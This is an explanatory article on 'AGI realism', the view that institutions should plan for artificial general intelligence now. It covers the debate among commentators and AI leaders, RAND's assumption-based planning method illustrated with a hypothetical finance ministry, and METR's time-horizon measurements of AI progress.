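# AGI realism: treating artificial general intelligence as a planning assumption

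## What AGI realism claims and where it comes from

AGI realism is the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work, may arrive soon enough and matter enough that governments, companies and other institutions should plan for it now. Heads of AI laboratories, a former White House adviser and several newspaper columnists hold versions of this view, but they disagree considerably about what the plans should contain. The broad view is older than its name, which comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who used it in June 2024 for a narrower doctrine about American national security.

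### Terms

People disagree about the exact threshold for AGI. A widely used definition comes from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this standard is economic, a system could meet it and still be poor at things nobody pays for. It also need not outperform humans at all paid work, only most of it. A tool that needs a person at every step would not qualify, because the definition requires autonomy.

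METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, cites another definition from a 1997 discussion of international security, which says AGI would be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, including the highest creativity. Two people who expect the same progress in AI can name different years for AGI because they define it differently. For example, a system might do most paid office work years before it could produce a new theory of physics.

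Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. One route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which then speed up development further. The speed of this loop is uncertain because research also needs computing power and experiments that take time.

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over when AGI or some other stated capability arrives. For illustration, someone might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by 2035, and a 20% chance of arriving after 2060 or never. Public statements usually give only a single year or a short range. They leave out how likely it is that the capability arrives earlier or later, which is what a planner most needs to know.

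### The argument and its limits

Proponents of AGI realism argue that AGI is a real possibility within an institution's planning period and that its effects would be very large. They conclude that the institution must include AGI in the plans it makes now.

Whether a plan needs to consider AGI depends largely on how long its effects will last. A town that buys office software on a two-year contract can ignore a technology that might arrive in 2035, but a ministry that trains doctors, approves power stations or sets pension rules cannot, because those decisions will still have effects then. Including AGI in a plan may mean no more than checking that the plan would not collapse if AGI arrived.

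A critic can deny that AGI is likely enough in the period to deserve attention, or that its effects would be so large. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that preparing in advance can help, so a critic can accept both premises and still doubt that anyone knows what to do. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* points out that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, but that it is unclear what this means in practice.

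AGI realists need not believe that AGI is certain, and an organisation can plan for it without predicting a date. In its charter, OpenAI calls the timeline uncertain but promises to stop competing with another project, and to help it, if that project shares its concern for safety and comes close to building AGI first. The trigger would typically be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

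They also don't have to think AGI is inevitable or desirable. A person can accept both premises, that companies may well build AGI soon and that its effects would be enormous, and believe the right plan is for governments to stop them.

### The doctrine that supplied the name

Aschenbrenner introduced the phrase "AGI Realism" in *Parting Thoughts*, the closing part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He presented it as a third way between two camps he considered unserious: the "doomers", who in his account call for indefinite pauses, and the "e/accs" (effective accelerationists), who want faster progress but, he argued, expect little more from it than good chatbots. He held that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that the dangers are real and need competent handling.

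The doctrine differs most clearly from the broad stance in its claim about American leadership. An official in Brussels or Beijing, or an American who would prefer a treaty, can think AGI possible by 2030 and plan for it without wanting the United States to develop it first. Aschenbrenner also made a bolder forecast than the broad stance requires. He expected superintelligence before the end of the decade, though he called this only the single most likely scenario and allowed for very large errors.

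However, Situational Awareness closes with an appeal that expresses the broad stance. Under the heading "What if we're right?", Aschenbrenner urged readers who found his story crazy to consider that the people who had built the technology expected AGI within the decade. A reader can take that question seriously while rejecting everything he wrote about China.

### How the stance reached a wide public

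In March 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein released a podcast interview titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming" with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. Klein said that person after person from AI laboratories and government had been telling him AGI was about to arrive. His sources expected it in two to three years, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the technology critic Max Read about this turn in press coverage. Klein also thought there was a good chance that, in retrospect, AI would prove to be what mattered in this era.

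Buchanan defined AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. He expected it to lead to economic, military and intelligence capabilities, and he wanted the United States to stay ahead, so he partly agreed with Aschenbrenner. But he declined to offer a detailed programme, saying it was consistent to conclude from the trend that the technology was coming soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028.

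The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus immediately objected in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, putting the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero and complaining that Klein had given little reason for his view beyond the word of insiders. Judging by the interview, the complaint about evidence is fair. Insiders know things outsiders do not, but those in industry also benefit when others believe them. Marcus's own confidence rested partly on his disappointment with the models of early 2025, and the period his forecast covers runs until March 2028.

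His second complaint was about planning. He argued that export controls on chips and vast spending on infrastructure rested on the assumption that AGI was near and that large language models (the technology behind chatbots) would lead to it. In his view, policymakers should therefore also consider the case in which the assumption is false, and pay for research into other approaches. This is compatible with the broad stance. Policies that make sense only if AGI arrives by 2028, or only if it doesn't, are equally fragile.

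Marcus and Klein also disagreed about what Buchanan was unsure of. Marcus thought he was unsure when AGI would arrive. In an update, Marcus reports that Klein later wrote to him that Buchanan had probably meant he was unsure what to do. Better forecasts would reduce only the uncertainty about timing.

Two people who both take AGI seriously can still be far apart on what to do about it, as an interview recorded the same week, on March 7, showed. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Klein how the federal government should prepare for AGI and suggested layoffs as an early step. Klein resisted, saying he would like to see a little of what this AI looked like before firing people to make room for it. He wanted the government to decide first what it would use AI for. In his example, if AI produces many more promising drug molecules,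 the delay moves to testing, which then needs more laboratory animals, more human volunteers and perhaps more regulators. Some offices would therefore grow while others shrank.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the same newspaper, followed within weeks with "Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I." AGIRecord's *Kevin Roose*, part of a collection of predictions about AI, records his forecast that one or more companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 and possibly in 2025. A company could make that claim without having built AGI. Roose's more durable point was that people should start preparing now, even if AGI came in 2036, a decade later than he expected. That argument depends little on the exact date, and it is about as clear a statement of AGI realism as the general press has produced.

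In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought policymakers together in the United States Capitol, according to the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). They discussed warning signs that might mark a move towards more general and autonomous systems, and "no-regrets" actions that the government could justify whatever happened.

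### How Hassabis and Wang put it in 2026

The most prominent recent statements come from people building the technology. In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, Hassabis called AGI "probably only a few short years away" and guessed that its impact might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. He also wrote that nobody knows for sure what will happen and that even the experts disagree. He concluded from the high stakes and the uncertainty that governments and companies should act before AGI arrives, and he proposed an American standards body to test the most advanced models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

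Demis Hassabis's estimate of when AGI will arrive moved several years earlier in about nine months. At Davos in January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away, as Marcus points out in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. A few months later, at Stanford, he said 2030, give or take a year. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* it was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029.

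Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* connects part of the movement with progress in agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. But Hassabis has acknowledged, according to Tom's Guide, that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public pay attention. That is a reason to read his phrasing with some care, though it does not show that his estimates are insincere.

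The estimates are more striking because his definition of AGI is strict. At Davos he said it would have to be able to come up with something like general relativity or start a new genre of art. He also required physical skill, where he thought robots were still far behind. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", described in Free Press Journal's *It's Soon*, which a system would pass by deriving general relativity by itself after being trained only on what people knew in 1911. Marcus accepts the strict definition but concludes that AGI will not come this decade.

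Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further on November 22, 2026. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on X, adding that what humanity did over the next year would have great consequences. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the post at length. The year is a deadline for human choices, not a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

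Wang was responding to news from two days earlier. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had said he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. Wang's reasoning, as set out in *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), went roughly as follows. The Riemann hypothesis may be the hardest intellectual problem ever posed. If AI can help solve it, a lack of raw intelligence no longer limits AI. AI still needs specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, but it has already closed similar gaps in coding and cybersecurity within two years. AI research is easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so models will probably automate it and begin to improve themselves. Research on biology, weapons and the economy could then move faster than people can follow.

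As of November 23, the proof looked solid but not settled. Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that it had passed several important computer checks and that, according to *Scientific American*, independent mathematicians considered it almost certainly valid. It is much less certain that this success will extend to every other field, because a computer can help check whether a proof is right, but much other work has no such test. Wang's remaining gaps, know-how and experimentation, are also large, and people who expect slow change think they will take up most of the time.

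Wang criticised the belief within the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that making it safe is the only problem left, calling it "lazy thinking". He repeated the point the next day, writing that "this path is not inevitable" in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. He was vague about what he wanted instead. The statistician Will Fithian, whose reaction appears in Common Dreams, noted that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene.

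### Neighbouring positions

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, observes in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that people in the field mean very different things by "artificial intelligence". Some expect systems that will soon do all human cognitive labour by themselves and others don't take that idea seriously, but both groups are optimistic about the technology as they understand it. Comparing AGI realism with three other positions helps to clarify what it is.

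Critics who call AGI a myth, as the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* does, argue that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that current systems do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" that may transform the economy but will take decades to do so, as electricity did. Some politicians want to ban superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, according to Common Dreams, would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

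## What a planning assumption is and how planners use one

Planners often have to treat a statement about the future as true before anyone can check it, and they call such a statement a planning assumption. Joint Publication 5-0, the US military's manual for planning joint operations, defines an assumption as a supposition about the current situation or future events that is "presumed to be true in the absence of facts" (quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*). An assumption must also be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue.

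### How an assumption differs from a fact, a forecast and a goal

A hypothetical finance ministry is writing a budget plan for 2027 through 2036. It raises most of its money from taxes on wages and expects to keep doing so. All figures for this ministry are illustrative.

A planning assumption is a statement that planners treat as true when they make a plan, even if they aren't sure of it. For example, a finance ministry might assume that "wages will remain the main tax base until 2036" and use that to work out how much it can spend. An assumption differs from a fact that officials can look up ("taxes on wages supplied 78% of revenue last year"), a forecast ("there is an 85% chance that taxes on wages will still supply more than half of revenue in 2036"), and a goal ("we want to lower taxes on wages by 2036"). Once the assumption is in the budget, readers can't see the 15% chance that it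 is wrong unless somebody writes it down.

The wage assumption meets the military tests. It fits what the ministry knows, it is realistic, and the ministry cannot set spending totals without some view of what it will be able to tax. "AGI will arrive by 2036" fails the last test, since officials can finish the budget without it. But they may already be assuming, without having noticed, that nothing like AGI will arrive by 2036, because their revenue figures depend on people continuing to do most paid work. Much of the argument for AGI realism is that institutions should notice this assumption and decide whether they believe it.

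Institutions plan for uncertain events such as recessions, election results and natural disasters. As recently as 2024, few planned for continued progress in AI the same way, even when they planned a decade ahead. Public debate about superintelligence may be part of the reason, because it seems to offer a choice between planning for a machine beyond human understanding and not planning for AI at all, which is easier. But firms are still working out how to use the AI they already have, so jobs would keep changing for years even if the technology stopped improving.

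### Finding the assumptions that matter

The best-known method for examining assumptions comes from RAND, an American research organisation that developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Army planners had usually extrapolated current trends into a single most likely future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) argued that this works in stable times but can go badly wrong when no single future is very likely. Planners using the RAND method start with an existing plan and look for ways it could fail.

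Planners first list what the plan takes for granted. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption more broadly than the military manual does, as any assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations. They deliberately apply the term whether or not the assertion is true, because people often mistake judgments for facts. For example, "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" sounds like a fact, but someone had to estimate the number indirectly.

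Many assumptions are not written in the plan, so planners have to infer them from what the organisation intends to do. The most useful statements of intent are those that reflect a choice. If a ministry's plan says "We will pay for pensions out of payroll contributions", planners can ask what would have to be true for this to be the right choice. They can't infer assumptions from "We will manage public money responsibly", because no ministry would plan to do the opposite.

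The RAND team applied the method to Army 21, an exercise about army doctrine up to 30 years ahead, and found 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. One was that the United States would have at least rough parity with any enemy in long-range weapons. Dewar, in his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, recommends showing the list to outsiders and telling them that it contains every crucial assumption the planners could think of. An outsider will often add an assumption that seemed too obvious to mention.

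The planners then identify the assumptions the plan depends on. By the 1993 definition, an assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if it proved false. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "important". The army cared a great deal about fighting alongside allies and spent heavily on preparing for it, but that assumption didn't meet the definition because the army could carry on in much the same way if it had to fight alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work did meet it, since the whole concept would be at risk if they stopped working. In the later book, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing".

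A rough calculation shows that the ministry's plan depends heavily on its wage assumption. Suppose national income is 1,000 billion, with 600 billion in wages taxed at 35% and 400 billion in profits taxed at 15%. Revenue is 210 + 60 = 270 billion. Now suppose AI moves 150 billion from wages to profits and leaves total income unchanged. Revenue falls to 157.5 + 82.5 = 240 billion, a loss of about 11%.

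Under the new split, national income would have to grow by 12.5% to bring revenue back to 270 billion. That could easily happen if AI made the economy much more productive. But some of the profits might go to foreign companies that the ministry cannot tax, and people who lost their jobs would need support.

### Finding the assumptions that could fail

Next, planners look for load-bearing assumptions that could fail within the plan's lifetime. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event in that period would make it false. Dewar and colleagues insist on distinguishing what could happen from what will happen, so planners don't need to know the most likely future at this stage.

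For example, the army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. The assumption could have failed because an enemy overran the continent, Europeans asked the Americans to leave, or voters at home wanted the troops back. Instead, it failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which planners would not have picked as the most plausible cause.

People find it hard to stop extrapolating from the news. For Army 21, the team asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and had to work out what the army's role should now be. They knew only that there had been no major nuclear war, and they could ask ten yes-or-no questions. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible and important. One question was whether the United Nations had become strong enough to enforce its own sanctions. Officials planning for 2036 could try the same exercise, and one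 of their first questions would probably be whether people still do most paid work.

AGI is only one possible threat to the wage assumption. An ageing population could shrink the workforce, or high earners could move their income into companies, where the ministry taxes it less. AI well short of AGI could also lower wages if it were good at the jobs that pay most of the tax. But AGI might arrive in 2034 and have little effect on wages by 2036 because firms were slow to adopt it. The ministry therefore has to ask what would happen to wages, and it can do much of this without settling what counts as AGI.

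### Setting signposts

A signpost is an event or threshold, chosen in advance, that clearly shows an assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail. Dewar and colleagues want the indication to be unambiguous and genuine, and they found it harder to make it unambiguous. In one of the Army 21 scenarios, for example, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Even three or four successful peacekeeping missions would not have shown that this was happening, so someone had to judge how many would be enough.

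An AI company's announcement that it has built AGI would be a poor signpost for the finance ministry, because the definition is disputed and the company has an interest in making the claim. A better signpost would be a fall of three percentage points in wages' share of national income over two years while output keeps growing. Hiring figures might give an earlier warning but would be harder to interpret, because hiring also falls in ordinary recessions.

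The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell provides the most detailed commercial case. It was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract natural gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic. The platform made sense only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had an informal agreement that limited the Soviet Union to 35% of their oil and gas markets. Shell's planners saw that better relations could end the limit and let in cheap Soviet gas. They wrote a scenario called "The Greening of Russia" and identified people who might lead such a change. These included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow in 1985 as his chief economic adviser.

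Dewar and colleagues took this story from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell. The story illustrates a signpost well, but it is weaker evidence that signposts generally work, because companies are less likely to publicise scenarios that didn't prove useful.

### Shaping actions and hedging actions

Signposts only provide warning, so planners who want to change what happens use shaping actions. These are meant to make an assumption hold, or to make it fail if planners would prefer that. Hedging actions prepare the organisation in case an assumption fails. Dewar explains the difference with a car that has been giving trouble before an important dinner. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour now whether you could borrow theirs for the dinner is a hedging action.

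How much an organisation can shape depends on how much it controls. The army could spend research money on keeping its long-range weapons effective, but it had little influence over the United Nations. A finance ministry in a small country can do little about AI research in California, but it can change a tax code that encourages firms to replace people with software by letting them write off the cost of software at once while charging them a contribution for every employee.

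The ministry should first decide whether it wants the assumption to hold. A country where people live well on income other than wages might be a better place, though it would need different taxes. The Army 21 participants faced the same choice. They examined the scenario in which the army lost much of its role abroad and did more at home, decided they preferred it to the present, and listed actions that would help bring it about.

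Hedging takes more work because planners have to imagine in some detail that the assumption has already failed. Shell did this with oil and gas prices. It worked to lower the cost of the Troll platform and refused to overinvest in new fields or buy other oil companies at the high prices of the time. When prices collapsed, it could buy reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier.

The ministry could find its own hedges by describing a 2034 budget round in which wages have fallen to 45% of national income, and asking what its officials would wish they had done. They would probably want a draft law that shifts taxation towards profits, consumption or land. They might also want better data on where AI companies earn their profits, and fewer spending promises that depend on payroll contributions.

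### Acting now or waiting

An organisation cannot take every action on these lists, so Dewar and colleagues offer a test of which ones are urgent. Planners first ask whether there will be any warning that the assumption is failing. If there will be, they ask whether it would leave enough time to complete the action. If there will be none, they ask whether they could still act quickly enough after the failure. If there would be enough time in either case, they can safely postpone the action. Otherwise, they should consider starting it now.

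Suppose the ministry's wage signpost would give it two years' warning of a serious loss of revenue. Raising an existing tax rate takes six months, so the ministry can wait for the signpost before doing that. A new kind of tax takes four years from the first consultation to the first payment, so if the ministry waits for the signpost, the money will arrive two years late. The ministry should therefore consider starting the slow parts now, such as consultation and drafting, though this doesn't mean it should introduce the tax today. Whether the preparation is worth the money depends on the consequences of being wrong, which the ministry has to calculate separately.

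Planners have to guess how much warning they will get. With recursive self-improvement, AGI might bring change faster than official statistics can record it. A ministry that thinks this plausible should assume a shorter warning time and start more of its preparations early.

Evidence that the method improves plans is thin. Dewar and colleagues conceded that nobody can prove a planning method's worth in the short term, or by following one plan without a rival to compare it with. Dewar later reported uses ranging from the US Navy to a water district and a small shop, but his evidence of benefits was anecdotal. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be counting on an endless economic boom. The planner was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar concluded that the company was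 not fully prepared for the fall but was not completely surprised by it.

### Four strengths of commitment

"Planning for AGI" can mean anything from reading a quarterly report to rebuilding the state, depending on whether an institution treats AGI as something to monitor, a contingency, the main case or the only case. The table shows what each approach would mean for the finance ministry.

| AGI in the plan | What the ministry does | If AGI cuts wages by 2036 | If wages hold up |
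|---|---|---|---|
| Something to monitor | Tracks wages' share of income and reviews the plan every year | It has some warning but nothing ready | It has spent almost nothing |
| A contingency | Budgets on the basis of wages and prepares a second tax system | It can switch fairly quickly | It has spent some staff time and money |
| The main case | Budgets for falling wage revenue and keeps a way back | It is largely ready | It has disrupted the tax system early but can reverse course |
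| The only case | Abolishes taxes on wages and spends the expected growth in advance | It does well only if it also guessed the effects correctly | It has a large deficit and no alternative |

Each step needs stronger evidence than the one before. To monitor AGI, the ministry only has to think it possible within ten years. A 10% chance may justify a contingency plan if the plan is cheap and being unprepared would do great damage. To make AGI the main case, the ministry would normally have to think it more likely than the alternatives and have a fairly definite idea of what it would do to wages. To make AGI the only case, the ministry would have to be close to certain about both.

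Disputes about AGI realism are often about which of these somebody has in mind. Gary Marcus criticised policies that make sense only if AGI is near and comes from large language models, which means they treat that assumption as the only case. He wanted to fund other approaches in case it proves false, which is an ordinary hedge. Kevin Roose's advice to start preparing even if AGI does not come until 2036 requires only a contingency plan. Leopold Aschenbrenner made superintelligence by the end of the decade his main case and wanted America to organise much of its national security around it.

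Tyler Cowen and Ezra Klein took different positions on this scale when they discussed the federal workforce. Cowen's suggestion of early layoffs treats AGI as at least the main case, because a government that fires people and turns out to be wrong would have to rehire and retrain them. Klein wanted to see what the technology could do first. They could disagree about this even if their forecasts were the same.

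A critic who shows that AGI is far from certain by 2030 has refuted plans that treat it as the only case, but not plans that treat it as a contingency. Nor does showing that AGI is plausible establish that a government should reorganise itself around it. An institution can reasonably use assumptions of different strengths for different decisions. The ministry might only monitor AI when it sets next year's tax rates, but prepare a contingency plan when it sets pension rules that will bind it for 40 years.

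### When planners mean different things by AI

A ministry's officials can all agree that AI will be very important and still have incompatible plans in mind. In a 2025 Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball saw this policy problem in the split between people who expect AGI and people who expect only "really good LLMs". He thought that governments could, with some hard work, adapt existing laws and institutions to handle better language models, but that AGI might force a country to rethink nearly all of them.

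Ball expected future systems to differ from the models of 2025 in two abilities. They would pursue aims over long periods while responding sensibly to events, and they would learn from experience as people do. The 2025 models had a crude form of memory that worked by adding written notes to each prompt. Ball guessed that someone would first build such future systems between 2029 and 2035, but he said he would not be surprised if it happened much later.

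Better language models would make workers more productive and perhaps raise the wages that a finance ministry can tax. AGI could let firms employ far fewer workers. If officials write "AI will transform the economy" into the plan, people who expect either outcome can agree to it, but the ministry still won't know whether to expect more or less tax revenue from wages.

Ball wanted more confidence before recommending a policy than before making a personal decision, because a policy can burden millions of people. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He suspected that dangerous biological and cyber capabilities were coming but was not sure enough about when or in what form. He promised publicly to reconsider if models learned to reflect on their reasoning and correct their own mistakes. When OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason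 step by step, he decided after a few weeks that this had happened. A year later he supported a successor bill, SB 53. In RAND's terms, he had chosen a signpost in advance and acted when it appeared.

Ball was cautious mainly because laws preserve the assumptions of the people who write them. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and he argued that this criterion was out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. He therefore favoured "no regrets" measures and laying foundations for institutions that a world with AGI might need.

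A reader replied beneath the essay that waiting also commits a government to a path, because AI politics may become so bitter that a sensible law can no longer pass. RAND's timing test helps show where this objection is strong. Ball could wait on SB 1047 because legislators were able to introduce another bill within about a year. The ministry could also follow his rule for its wage statistics and its draft tax law, which would be useful if wages shrank for any reason. But consulting on a new tax would hurt the government politically whether or not AGI comes, so it is not a no-regrets measure. The ministry has four years of work to do and would get only two years of warning, so it would have to start before it had the confidence that Ball asks for.

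## Measured AI progress and the dispute over where it leads

How much warning a planner gets depends partly on how fast AI is improving. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The longest horizon grew from a few minutes in early 2023 to about a working week in late 2026. Some people extend this trend and conclude that AI will soon do most AI research by itself. Others think the tasks are too unlike real work, or that current methods will never lead to AGI.

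### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and reasoning tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and recorded how often each agent succeeded. METR defines a task's length as the average time taken by the people who succeeded, or uses an estimate if nobody has completed it.

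METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve for each agent. This is an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. One way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

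Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and b is 1. It would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who needs reliable work.

A four-hour horizon means that an agent has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours. The agent itself may finish in minutes. The figure applies only to tasks like those METR used, not to everything people do in four hours.

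METR measures task length because it predicts failure well. METR explained in its 2025 post about the paper that agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step. It also conceded that the models of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's job.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave revised figures based on 228 tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, compared with 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

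The estimates became less precise as models improved, because METR can't tell where a model's limit is without tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) points out that the model's horizon was about 12 hours, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May METR could say little more about Claude Mythos Preview than that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

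Estimates of the trend depend on the period and the tasks. In the January figures, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. With METR's older set of tasks, it had doubled every 109 days since 2024.

### The update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published results on harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which examines abilities that matter for AI research. The added tasks include some that should take people far longer than the earlier ones and some that are more open-ended.

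*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the longest tasks AI can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is growth of about ten times a year, compared with about 3.3 times for a doubling time of seven months. The new doubling time is longer than January's 89 days, but METR had changed the tasks, so the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed.

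The models did much worse when the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also asked them to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports both results, citing an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

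According to the same report, this is probably because much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. It works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where people may disagree about what counts as success or need months to judge it. Sayash Kapoor, one of the two proponents of the "normal technology" view, was not surprised by the weak results and welcomed the more creative tests.

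Two kinds of task are too few to show how far behind the models are on judgement in general, but the results matter for AGI because much paid work depends on judgement.

### Extending the trend to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, assuming 40-hour weeks and 50 working weeks a year. To grow from 16 hours to 167, the horizon has to increase by a factor of 10.4, or 3.4 doublings. That would take about 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or 24 months at seven.

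METR's newest value gives a later starting point. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week means 40 hours, it needs only 2.1 more doublings. The last row of the table repeats the calculation for an 80% horizon, assuming, as in the earlier illustration, that it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
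| 16 hours, 50% success | 3.4 | 12 | 24 |
| 40 hours, 50% success | 2.1 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 hours, 80% success (assumed) | 4.1 | 15 | 28 |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the middle row points to spring 2027 at the faster rate and around November 2027 at the slower one. The last row points to late 2027 and early 2029, respectively.

Errors in the horizons would not change these dates much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts that failed. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

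METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. Because they would work faster than the people who did the easier tasks, the hardest tasks would look too short, which could distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

The sum also assumes that the growth continues. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post written after the January revision, argues that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of companies' spending on computing power. A company that uses 2% of its computing power for this training can raise the amount tenfold without buying more chips, but a company that already uses 50% cannot. The post forecast slower progress in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no clear sign of a slowdown yet, but one could still come in 2027.

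Even if the calculation is right, it predicts only that AI will complete half of a set of month-long tasks. These tasks mostly involve software, and they have clear instructions and results that are fairly easy to check. A system could complete half of them and still fall well short of AGI.

### Doubts about the chart

Gary Marcus objects to the 50% standard in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that unreliability is the main problem with this kind of AI and that a test requiring success only half the time does not address it. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown similarly but are much shorter. Claude Mythos Preview's was about four hours. Nobody has good data on horizons at 95% or 99% reliability, which many employers would want before letting a system work unsupervised.

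He adds that the chart covers only software, so it is little evidence of whether a model could, for example, watch a new film and discuss the plot sensibly. Models have also progressed outside software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra leads this index with 166 points, and Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that its lead comes from mathematics.

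In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises both METR's tasks and the people it timed, whom he calls a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR itself had listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, the agent doesn't interact with other agents, and few tasks limit its resources or penalise mistakes severely. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

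That goes too far. Models that complete most hour-long programming tasks are more useful to programmers than earlier models that failed nearly all of them, even if the tasks are tidy. Witkin's points are stronger against precise claims, such as the claim that an AI system can do "a week's work".

Some evidence suggests that the horizons understated what AI could do in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff points to agents that had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), projects that would take people weeks or months. The agents' work was imperfect but better than their measured horizons suggested, though the tasks were unusually well specified.

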